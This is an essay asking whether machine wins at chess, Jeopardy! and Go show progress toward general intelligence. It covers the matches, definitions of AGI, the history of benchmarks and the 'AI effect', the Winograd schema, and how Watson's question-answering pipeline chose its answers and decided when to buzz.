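# Does a computer's win at Jeopardy! or Go show progress toward general intelligence?

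## What happened in the matches, and what is in dispute?

Since 1997, computers have beaten leading human players in public matches at chess, the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go. The results are a matter of record, but people have argued ever since about how much they show beyond skill at the game. Some observers took the wins as a sign that machines were approaching human intelligence in general, and some went on to expect driverless cars or machines that outthink everyone. Others replied that the computer had only learned to play one game.

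### The three matches

Deep Blue, an IBM chess supercomputer, played two matches against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. Kasparov won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4 to 2. Deep Blue won the rematch, in New York in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½, with a draw worth half a point to each side. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth. Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions. The match was close, and later analysis indicates that Kasparov could have drawn the second game from the position in which he resigned.

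IBM's next public challenge was *Jeopardy!*, in which three contestants compete on general knowledge. The host reads a clue worded as a statement, and the first contestant to press a buzzer must reply with the question that the clue answers. One clue in the match gave the title of a Muriel Barbery novel as "This of the Hedgehog", and the correct response was "What is Elegance?" A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles, a single contestant bets on the answer. In Final Jeopardy, at the end, all three write down a response and a bet.

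A *Jeopardy!* player needs to remember many facts, interpret oddly worded clues, and judge quickly whether a guess is worth the risk. Markoff (2011), in his *New York Times* report *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, added luck and button-pressing. Using the buzzer takes skill because a light shows when contestants may press, and anyone who presses too early loses about a quarter of a second.

Watson, the IBM system, faced the two most famous champions in the show's history. Ken Jennings had won 74 games in a row and Brad Rutter had won more than $3 million in prize money, according to PBS (2011). They played on 14 January 2011 at an IBM laboratory north of New York City, in front of company executives and clients, and the programme went out over three evenings in February. Although there were three episodes, there were only two games. Markoff gives the scores of the first game and The Christian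 Science Monitor's *Watson on Jeopardy* those of the second:

| | Watson | Ken Jennings | Brad Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Second game | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

The totals make the contest look more one-sided than it was. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that if Jennings had won one more Daily Double late in the second game, the final clue might have decided the result. The totals also depend on speed, because a contestant who knows the answer but buzzes second earns nothing. In one round Watson beat both men to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues. Rutter and Jennings did not think Watson's speed was necessarily unfair.

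Go has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 in the full-sized game. A stone never moves once it is down, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and the aim is to control more territory. The game is hard because there are so many possibilities. A Go player has around 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess (35 to the fourth power) and 3.9 billion in Go. The player must also judge which of the resulting positions are good. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) say that Go had long been difficult for computers because the search is so large and positions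 are hard to evaluate.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, a feat many had thought was at least ten years away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the holder of 18 world titles, 4–1. More than 200 million people watched, according to ITPro.

The three machines had little in common internally. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of chess positions, Watson ran hundreds of language-analysis programs over a store of texts, and AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from games against itself. These differences matter for the argument because "a computer beat the champion" describes three quite different achievements.

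### Words that the argument turns on

All three were narrow AI, which engineers build or train for one task or a small family of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. People have this ability to some degree. A good chess player can also learn to cook or read a contract, but Deep Blue could not have played draughts.

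Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, but more precise definitions differ. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI in its charter as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in September 2026.

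The same machine could easily meet one of these two definitions and fail the other. A system trained separately, at huge expense, in each of several thousand occupations might well meet the charter's definition. It would fail ARC Prize's if it then needed another enormous round of training to pick up a card game that a child learns in an afternoon. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this meant and what the systems would be smarter at. Musser's article for *Scientific American*, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is about how the meaning of "AGI" has drifted.

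A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so an AGI that matched an ordinary adult in every area would still fall far short of it. Neither term has an agreed threshold.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A match against a champion serves a similar purpose but is a cruder measure, because the score depends on the opponent and how well he plays that week.

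The last term is transfer, which means using what somebody built or learned for one task on a different task. People often confuse two kinds. In the stronger kind, the trained system itself carries over, as when a person who knows Spanish finds Italian easier. In the weaker kind, only the method carries over, and engineers train a new system on new data. IBM was counting on transfer of some kind from the start. Markoff reported that IBM planned, on the day after the final broadcast, to announce work with Columbia University and the University of Maryland on an assistant for doctors, and that a voice-operated version might be possible in as little as 18 months.

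### Three claims in one headline

When somebody says that a win at *Jeopardy!* or Go was "a breakthrough for AI", the sentence may carry any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the win is an engineering advance, for example that Watson answers trivia clues in ordinary English faster and more accurately than any program before it. Comparing Watson with earlier question-answering programs can test this claim without considering general intelligence.

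A bolder claim is that Watson's win over Jennings and Rutter is evidence of progress toward general intelligence, meaning machines that can handle whatever task we give them. That depends on whether what made Watson good at *Jeopardy!* transfers to other tasks, which a comparison with older quiz programs won't settle.

Another claim is that the win justifies expecting driverless cars or superintelligence soon. This forecast requires both general progress and some idea of its pace. For driverless cars, it also requires a reason to think that skill with words or board positions helps a computer handle a wet road or avoid a cyclist.

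One can consistently accept the engineering claim and reject the other two, and well-informed people did so at the time. *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day*, a 2011 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, credits Watson with "genuine technical advances" but says the real stroke of genius was the choice of game. *Jeopardy!* clues resemble the who, what, where and when questions that researchers had been giving such systems for years, and the public needs no training to understand what beating a champion means. On that view, the match was a good demonstration of progress on a familiar research problem.

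David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, made a strong version of the engineering claim two years later, describing a computer that had been better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions in natural language (Ferrucci, 2013). But when people asked him whether Watson was HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, he pointed to the computer on *Star Trek*, which answers questions and takes follow-ups. Markoff reports that he shared none of the fears about machines usurping humans. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* quotes him as saying, "The goal is not to model the human brain." The PBS report of the match, however, called it a major victory for scientists building computers that simulate the workings of the human brain. Anyone who learned of Watson from that sentence was given the bolder claim, based on a premise that Ferrucci had rejected.

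Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was even more cautious, telling National Geographic's *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011) that Watson's importance to the field would remain unknown until IBM published a technical report. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had already given an overview of the system's design before the match, but Minsky's caution is still reasonable. A televised score gives very little information about which parts of a system produced the win, and whether any of the system will be useful for other tasks depends on those parts.

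Others went further. Jennings joked that "quiz show contestant" might be the first job that Watson made redundant but would not be the last. Ten years after his defeat, Lee Sedol called AlphaGo a "roadmap to the future", in a statement that ITPro quotes. His experience of playing AlphaGo is a reason to listen to him about its Go, but it doesn't give him special knowledge of what comes after Go.

### A disagreement about the strength of evidence

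Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the scores, and a sensible sceptic need not say that the wins are no evidence at all. The disagreement is about how much evidence they are, and a little probability makes it easier to see. Let G stand for "machines have come substantially closer to general intelligence" and W for the win. Bayes' rule then says:

odds of G after the win = odds of G before the win × P(W | G) / P(W | not G)

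The fraction at the end is how many times likelier the win was if G is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gave G a 10% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks a win at *Jeopardy!* was ten times likelier if G is true, her 10% should rise to about 53%. If she thinks a large, well-funded team could have built a quiz machine almost as easily without any general progress, and puts the ratio at 1.2, it should rise only to about 12%. These numbers are made up, but an enthusiast and a sceptic who watched the same programme differ by roughly this much. Language Log noticed that *Jeopardy!* clues resemble ordinary research questions, which is a reason to pick a lower ratio, though proof that Watson's components worked well on quite different problems would support a higher one.

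### The question returns in 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, while ARC Prize measured 62.7% under the conditions it uses to compare different companies' models.

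Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call the model AGI. In effect, it accepted the engineering claim and a good part of the claim about general progress. Johnson objected in Information Age to moving so quickly from particular tests to claims of a new era, which is much the same objection that sceptics had to the game wins.

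Watson played a quiz in 2011, whereas OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, and reported leading results in software engineering and several sciences. A company's own demonstrations are weak evidence of how a system performs in ordinary use, and Axios noted that this remained to be seen. Still, the range of tasks makes it harder to argue that the machine has "only learned one game".

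That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that there was still no "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that some people replied to LeCun that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers and that the label hardly mattered. Forecasts made after a game win tend to treat driverless cars and superintelligence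 as successive stages of progress. LeCun used the lack of fully self-driving cars to argue that superintelligence had not arrived.

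## Why did researchers treat games as tests of intelligence, and did they change the test once machines won?

Researchers wrote about what a computer's win at chess would mean decades before one happened. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950, and Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, gives Shannon's reasons for choosing the game. Its moves and goal are exactly defined, and it is neither trivial to solve nor too hard to solve well. Shannon also predicted that, because most people thought chess required thinking, a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

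In 1958 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and said that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Clever people were supposed to be good at chess, so whatever let a machine play well was presumably what made people clever. Employers reasoned similarly. Ensmenger found that many early advertisements for programming jobs asked for an aptitude for chess or music.

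This reasoning only works if the machine plays well for the same reasons that people do. Newell and Simon therefore insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued computer chess as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took nearly forty years, and by then chess programmers had long since dropped the requirement that a program simulate human thought.

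Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician, defended chess research more modestly. In the mid-1960s his computer at a Moscow physics institute was playing a match by telegraph against one at Stanford, and the physicists complained about the machine time it used. Kronrod replied that chess was the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, took up the comparison. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) imagined somebody asking the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 why he didn't study elephants, which are far more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed.

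Geneticists studied fruit flies to find principles of heredity that also held for other animals, and they chose flies because they were easy to study. If chess is a fruit fly in this sense, chess research should be judged by whether it taught researchers something they could use elsewhere, not by whether a program beat the champion.

### Why contests suited the field

Draughts and Go also have exact rules, but Ensmenger argues that chess became the favourite because its players had already built most of what a laboratory needs. Their notation turned old games into data that a computer could store. They had books of openings, collections of endgame puzzles, numerical ratings, and tournaments with procedures for settling disputes. A programmer could change one part of a program in the morning and have some idea by evening whether it played better. Researchers working on language or deductive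 reasoning had no comparable way of showing progress.

Contests were also dramatic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play MacHack, an MIT program, and he lost. A newsletter for AI researchers announced with delight that "the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". He had never claimed to be a strong player, and the result had no bearing on his criticism of AI, but people cited it against him for years. American and Soviet programs played matches during the Cold War, and in 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

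In *AI as Sport*, a book review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) suspected that people in big companies found it easier to justify computer chess as advertising than as science. Chess research could also be awkward for government funders. In the 1970s, McCarthy explained to an official at DARPA, the American military research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The official accepted the point but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

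### What winning cost

The programs that won tournaments examined moves and replies to a fixed depth and chose their moves on the assumption that the opponent would always make the best reply. This method was easy to program and hard to break, and it became stronger as computers got faster. Shannon had preferred programs that, like grandmasters, look closely at only a few promising moves. After a program that relied on search won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned his approach.

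McCarthy thought this had been a scientific loss. Human players discard most moves without examining them, and early programs were designed to do the same, but they sometimes discarded good moves, so from about 1969 programmers had the computer examine every move. (McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue discarded some moves deep in its search.) An early Soviet program could treat a move as suspect if a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped that idea too, and in 1997 their programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times. People also divide a board into regions, think about each one, and then consider how they interact, which chess programs had never done.

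McCarthy gave the example of chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they divide every problem into parts, but the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply. If the wider board gave each side four times as many moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 256 times as many sequences, and each further move would quadruple that factor.

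John McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical personal computers, so that programs could win only through better ideas.

Monty Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments and whose book McCarthy was reviewing, considered the same history an example of science at its best. He thought competition led programmers to keep good ideas in their next programs and drop bad ones. But they could also drop an idea because its first crude version lost games, which is a poor reason if the aim is to understand thinking.

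Draughts provides a better reply to McCarthy. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that learned from its own wins and losses, partly because he wanted to understand learning. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues began in 1989, did not try to imitate people. It searched at least 19 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and stored the result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion in all. Hayes (2012), in *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to sustain the complaint that such a program wins without understanding the game. Methods like Chinook's had proved useful in bioinformatics and in optimisation, the search for the best of many possible arrangements, while programs modelled on human thought had been less fruitful.

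Ensmenger is harsher about chess research, concluding that it produced little fundamental theory. He and Hayes can both be right, because they judge it by different standards. An engineer can use fast search to compare protein sequences without learning anything about how a grandmaster thinks. Schaeffer himself, writing with Mikhail Donskoy in 1989, called the dominance of search a "fall from grace" and thought it unfortunate that computer chess researchers had found such a powerful idea so early.

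### From tournaments to shared datasets

Most fields of AI had no human champion like Kasparov to test their programs against. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which didn't require them to promise results. They showed each other toy demonstrations, and one recalled the standard of success as "Oh my God it does that?" This worked while everybody knew everybody else, but by the late 1990s the field had grown too large for it, and researchers turned to benchmarks.

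Researchers working on handwriting recognition had met the same problem much earlier. In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had developed methods, but each had tested its own only on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punched cards. They then tried other people's methods on this common set. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, got only 19.6% right. Guessing would have scored about 3%, so the method did work, but nobody outside the laboratory could have known how much worse it did on other samples.

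Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. Woody Bledsoe, one of the inventors whose method had done so badly, developed it on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on that of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first recorded case of testing a program on examples that weren't used to develop it, a practice that is now universal. Separate examples are needed because a program can score perfectly on those it has already seen just by storing them.

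In the common task method, organisers publish a dataset, define a task, such as naming the letter in each picture, and keep back part of the data for testing. They score every program on the same measure and rank the results. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, credits the linguist Mark Liberman with the name "common task framework" and traces its conventions to the 1970s. Orr and Kang emphasise a DARPA programme of the 1980s that made shared tests an official way of judging progress.

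The method has been extremely productive. This is a little surprising, because machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, while statisticians advise locking it away so that people can't keep checking their score and gradually fit their program to the test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and counts the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as their great triumph. The change from 78.4% to 19.6% described above helps explain why researchers wanted a common test, even an imperfect one.

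Sociologists have found drawbacks similar to those McCarthy saw in chess. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking helped create a field devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. They accept that this brought remarkable achievements, but think it held back work on problems such as explaining a system's decisions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts their observation that several rival methods faded soon after the deep learning boom of about 2014. When prestigious publication depends on the top score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

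That last point describes the incentives persuasively. The disappearance of the rival methods is weaker evidence, because deep learning may simply have worked better, and Koch and Peterson only partly blame the benchmarks. Accuracy rankings can't settle the matter, since they don't show what the neglected methods might have achieved with equal money and effort.

Orr and Kang are more concerned with how a convenient dataset comes to stand for a whole ability. Highleyman called his cards a "temporary standard" and said that a formal one should be better thought out and more complete, but other researchers adopted the cards anyway. An earlier study by Koch and others found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields. People treat a win at chess as progress in "intelligence" in the same way that they treat a score on one collection of pictures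 as progress in "vision".

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that once a machine succeeds at a task, people stop regarding that task as a sign of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. McCarthy said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The computer scientist Moshe Vardi quoted him in a 2012 column for *Communications of the ACM*, which also cited the philosopher John Searle's dismissal of Watson on the grounds that it did not know it had won. In *Yes, But*, Gershenfeld (2015) called the evaluation of AI "an exercise in moving goal posts". He thought people had declined to be impressed both when computers won at chess by analysing more moves and when they won at *Jeopardy!* by storing more facts.

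In 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in their 1997 rematch, McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he had been wrong, and noticed how many people were rushing to say that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. Such a quick change of view looks suspicious, because newspapers had billed the match as a contest between mind and machine.

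Remarks like these are most of the evidence for the AI effect, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If one person says in 1958 that chess is the core of intellect and another says in 1997 that it isn't, that doesn't show that either changed their mind, because they may always have disagreed. To show that a particular sceptic changed the test, you need evidence that she accepted it before the machine passed it.

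A researcher who rejects a test after a machine passes it may still have a good reason. Suppose a pupil gets every question right on a French exam, and the teacher then discovers that he had memorised the answer sheet without knowing any French. She would be right to disregard the mark, and nobody would accuse her of raising the standard, because she has learned that pupils can pass the exam without the ability it was supposed to measure. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Sometimes the only way to discover that a test's validity is low is to see how somebody passes it.

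However, a critic who is just a bad loser can give the same answer. To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether the critic stated the standard before the win, and whether the objection depends on how the system works or only on the fact that a machine won.

McCarthy criticized computer chess before Deep Blue won, and he later specified what the programs lacked. Vardi counted him among those who dismissed Deep Blue, which seems odd for the man who complained of the AI effect. But McCarthy had been making the same criticism in 1989, when he thought a program might beat the world champion as early as 1992. He told an audience of chess programmers that they were mostly sportsmen and businessmen who published too little, and that computer chess had therefore failed to serve AI as the fruit fly had served genetics. In 1997 he named the mechanisms that chess programs lacked and a task, wide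 chess, on which he expected their absence to show.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in 1996, the year of Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue. He now believed that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. He revised his view after the event, but he openly admitted the change and based it on how the machine played.

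Still, the aeroplane comparison is a problem for sceptics, because aeroplanes do fly. If working differently from us were enough to disqualify a machine, no machine could ever pass. Gershenfeld goes further and suggests that human intelligence is itself "a collection of really good hacks", in which case finding a trick inside Deep Blue is no objection. I don't think this justifies the inference from chess to general intelligence, because a person has a very large collection of hacks and Deep Blue had a few for one game. But it does show that critics who object to a machine's mechanism should be able to name another task on which that mechanism will fail, as McCarthy did. Searle named no such task when he commented on Watson. His remark concerns whether a machine understands what it is doing, which no quiz score could have settled either way.

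The builders also changed their standard, keeping winning as the test but dropping Newell and Simon's condition about human thought. Anyone who cites the 1958 claim about the core of intellect in support of Deep Blue should also cite that condition.

### A test that researchers tried to make trick-proof

In language research, the designers of one test anticipated these arguments. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that researchers see whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, instead of arguing about whether machines can think. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought this rewarded the wrong things. He objected that the machine has to pretend to be somebody it isn't, that it can fill the time with jokes and evasions, and that judges often disagree.

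In 2012 Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge instead. Each question contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing one word reverses the answer. In the example that gave the test its name, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A person sees at once that "they" means the councilmen, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The designers believed that a machine would need everyday knowledge and reasoning to do the same.

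They also said in advance what would make a question unsuitable. In a sentence saying that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can tell that "they" means the women without understanding the situation, because pills can't be pregnant. Question writers had to exclude such clues, including statistical ones about which words usually occur together.

The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a score above 90%; people scored about 92 to 96%. Four programs entered the 2016 contest, and the best got 58% in the first round, barely better than guessing between two answers. The 2018 contest was not held because there were too few promising entrants. In 2019 researchers reached 90.1% on the original questions by taking a language model, a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, and training it further on similar problems. In 2020 OpenAI's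 GPT-3 scored 88.3% without this extra training.

Researchers generally treat the Winograd Schema Challenge as defeated, and they did make a new test, WinoGrande (2019), which has 44,000 problems. Davis and Morgenstern can't fairly be accused of denying the result, since they later helped write "The defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". One objection to the 90.1% score was that a model trained on thousands of similar sentences may have picked up patterns in the wording that the question writers failed to remove. That objection fits the standard Davis and Morgenstern had set beforehand.

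GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss because nobody had trained it specifically on the format. Its score of 88.3% was too low to win the prize, and its training text may have included copies of the questions, since lists of them had been public for years. A sceptic who relies on that possibility should test it, for instance by writing new questions and seeing whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the sceptic has to give the model credit for the task or explain what else is missing.

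Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at MIT, was one of the few people who set such a standard for Watson before they knew the result. MIT Technology Review published his article, *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence* (2011), in the week of the broadcast. He wrote that winning a contest is not in itself a scientific achievement: "It all depends on how it's done." He wanted to know whether Watson used common sense. One clue, in a category that required rhymes, was "It's where Pele stores his ball", and the answer was "What's a soccer locker?" A computer can easily retrieve the fact that Pelé played football, but the program also has to establish that athletes keep their things in lockers and that this fact is relevant.

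A year after the match, Hayes had read the IBM team's account of Watson's design but still couldn't tell how Watson had correctly answered a clue about something on your wall that is right twice a day even when broken. Watson might have reasoned about 12-hour clocks in a 24-hour day, or it might have found the phrase in a list of children's riddles.

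## How did Watson win, and what happened when it was given other work?

Hayes could not trace how Watson had answered one particular clue, but the IBM team published an account of how the system worked in general. They called the design DeepQA (QA stands for question answering). Ferrucci and colleagues discuss a clue that illustrates most of the design: "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Nixon.

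### One clue, step by step

Watson had no internet connection during play, so the team loaded its sources beforehand. They started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. A program then found related web pages and added their most informative passages to the collection.

Watson analysed each clue's grammar and looked for a word giving the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver". In the pardon clue, that word is only "he". The team found 2,500 different words of this kind in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so special rules for the common types would not have been enough.

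Watson then ran several search engines over the sources and took possible answers from the results, such as document titles and the names of people in passages. It collected several hundred candidates, because the aim at this stage was only to avoid missing the right answer. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Later steps could not recover an answer that the search had missed. A quick filter then reduced the list to about 100.

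Watson then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. With "Nixon" added, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs scored how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the clue and the sentence shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for long stretches of similar text, such as the date. These two programs could hardly separate Nixon from Ford, since both names are in the sentence. A third compared who did what to whom. The clue describes the person who was pardoned, and in the sentence that is Nixon, so Ford scored lower.

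Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

None of these programs was reliable alone, so the team ran Watson on many clues whose answers they knew. A learning program used the results to set the weight of each score for each kind of clue. Watson then combined each candidate's weighted scores into a single confidence figure, an estimate of the probability that the candidate was right.

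This also makes Hayes's question about the stopped clock harder to answer. If the riddle was in Watson's sources, the matching text would have raised the score of the right answer. A program that checked what type of thing the clue described might also have raised it, so the confidence figure could have come partly from each.

The last step was deciding whether to buzz. If the confidence is c and the clue is worth D dollars, the expected gain from answering is:

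c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D

By this simple calculation, a contestant should answer whenever c is above 50%, but the best threshold also depends on the scores and on what the opponents might do. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that in one early position an ordinary contestant's threshold for buzzing should be 42 to 44%. On the last clue before Final Jeopardy, a player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to buzz on almost any guess, because otherwise the game is lost.

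An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. Most of the work was separate checks that could run at the same time, so the team spread it over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds.

### How good were the answers?

Ferrucci and colleagues measured both the share of clues that a player answered and the player's precision, which is the share of those answers that were right. A system can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, provided its confidence estimates are reasonably accurate.

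| | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's earlier system, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings during his winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The earlier system, PIQUANT, had been among the best five or so in a US government evaluation of question answering, but at *Jeopardy!* it would have lost money even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident. IBM spent only four weeks adapting it to the game, and the researchers accept that more work would have helped. Even so, going from that result to 85% precision on 70% of clues was a large engineering advance.

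Jennings's 62% and Watson's 70% are not directly comparable, because Jennings was competing with two other people for the buzzer and Watson was tested without opponents. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players in their records tried to buzz on about 85.5% of clues and were right 91.5% of the time. The 2010 version of Watson was therefore still worse than the best humans at answering clues. It improved before the televised match, and in the autumn of 2010 it won 39 of 55 practice games against former champions.

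Watson's DeepQA software depended on search to find possible answers, but it also had to choose between them. A critic in The New Atlantis made too little of that work when he described Watson as essentially a search engine with some basic language processing on top. Most clues contain distinctive words, and the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram had shown that putting the clues straight into Google gets you a good part of the way. But when IBM tested a system that used text search alone, its confidence figures barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A web user can read a page of results and pick out the answer, whereas Watson had to pick one itself and lost money when it was wrong.

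### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle in that war. Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

Watson treated the category as one piece of evidence among many, and usually a weak one, whereas a human contestant would treat it as a rule and never consider a Canadian city. *Jeopardy!* categories are often puns or loose hints, and Ferrucci told Markoff that a category called U.S. cities can have answers that are countries, people or European cities. According to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, the team at first let categories rule out answers,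 then switched this off because Watson got more clues right without it. This account comes second-hand from a former colleague of the researchers, who adds that Final Jeopardy categories are never jokes, so the change that helped on the rest of the board did harm there.

Watson would have given American cities more weight if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". According to eWeek, Ferrucci suggested two other reasons for the error. Several American cities are also named Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League.

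Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, according to a 2011 article by Stephen Baker quoted in Mind Matters (2019). eWeek gives about 30% for Watson's answer, so the exact figure is uncertain. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but Final Jeopardy requires a response. It had bet only $947 of its $36,681.

Garry Kasparov, who had himself lost to an IBM machine, said after the match that Watson reminded him of chess computers, which play superbly in most positions but fail badly in a few and cannot identify which. He would not want to be the patient who received the medical equivalent of "Toronto". His worry is sensible, but "Toronto" is an odd example of it, because Watson's confidence in that answer was only 14% and its bet was small. A doctor who saw "14%" beside a suggestion would have fair warning. Kasparov's point is stronger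 when applied to the confidence estimates themselves, because Watson had learned to make them from thousands of *Jeopardy!* clues and there was no guarantee that they would be as good for patients.

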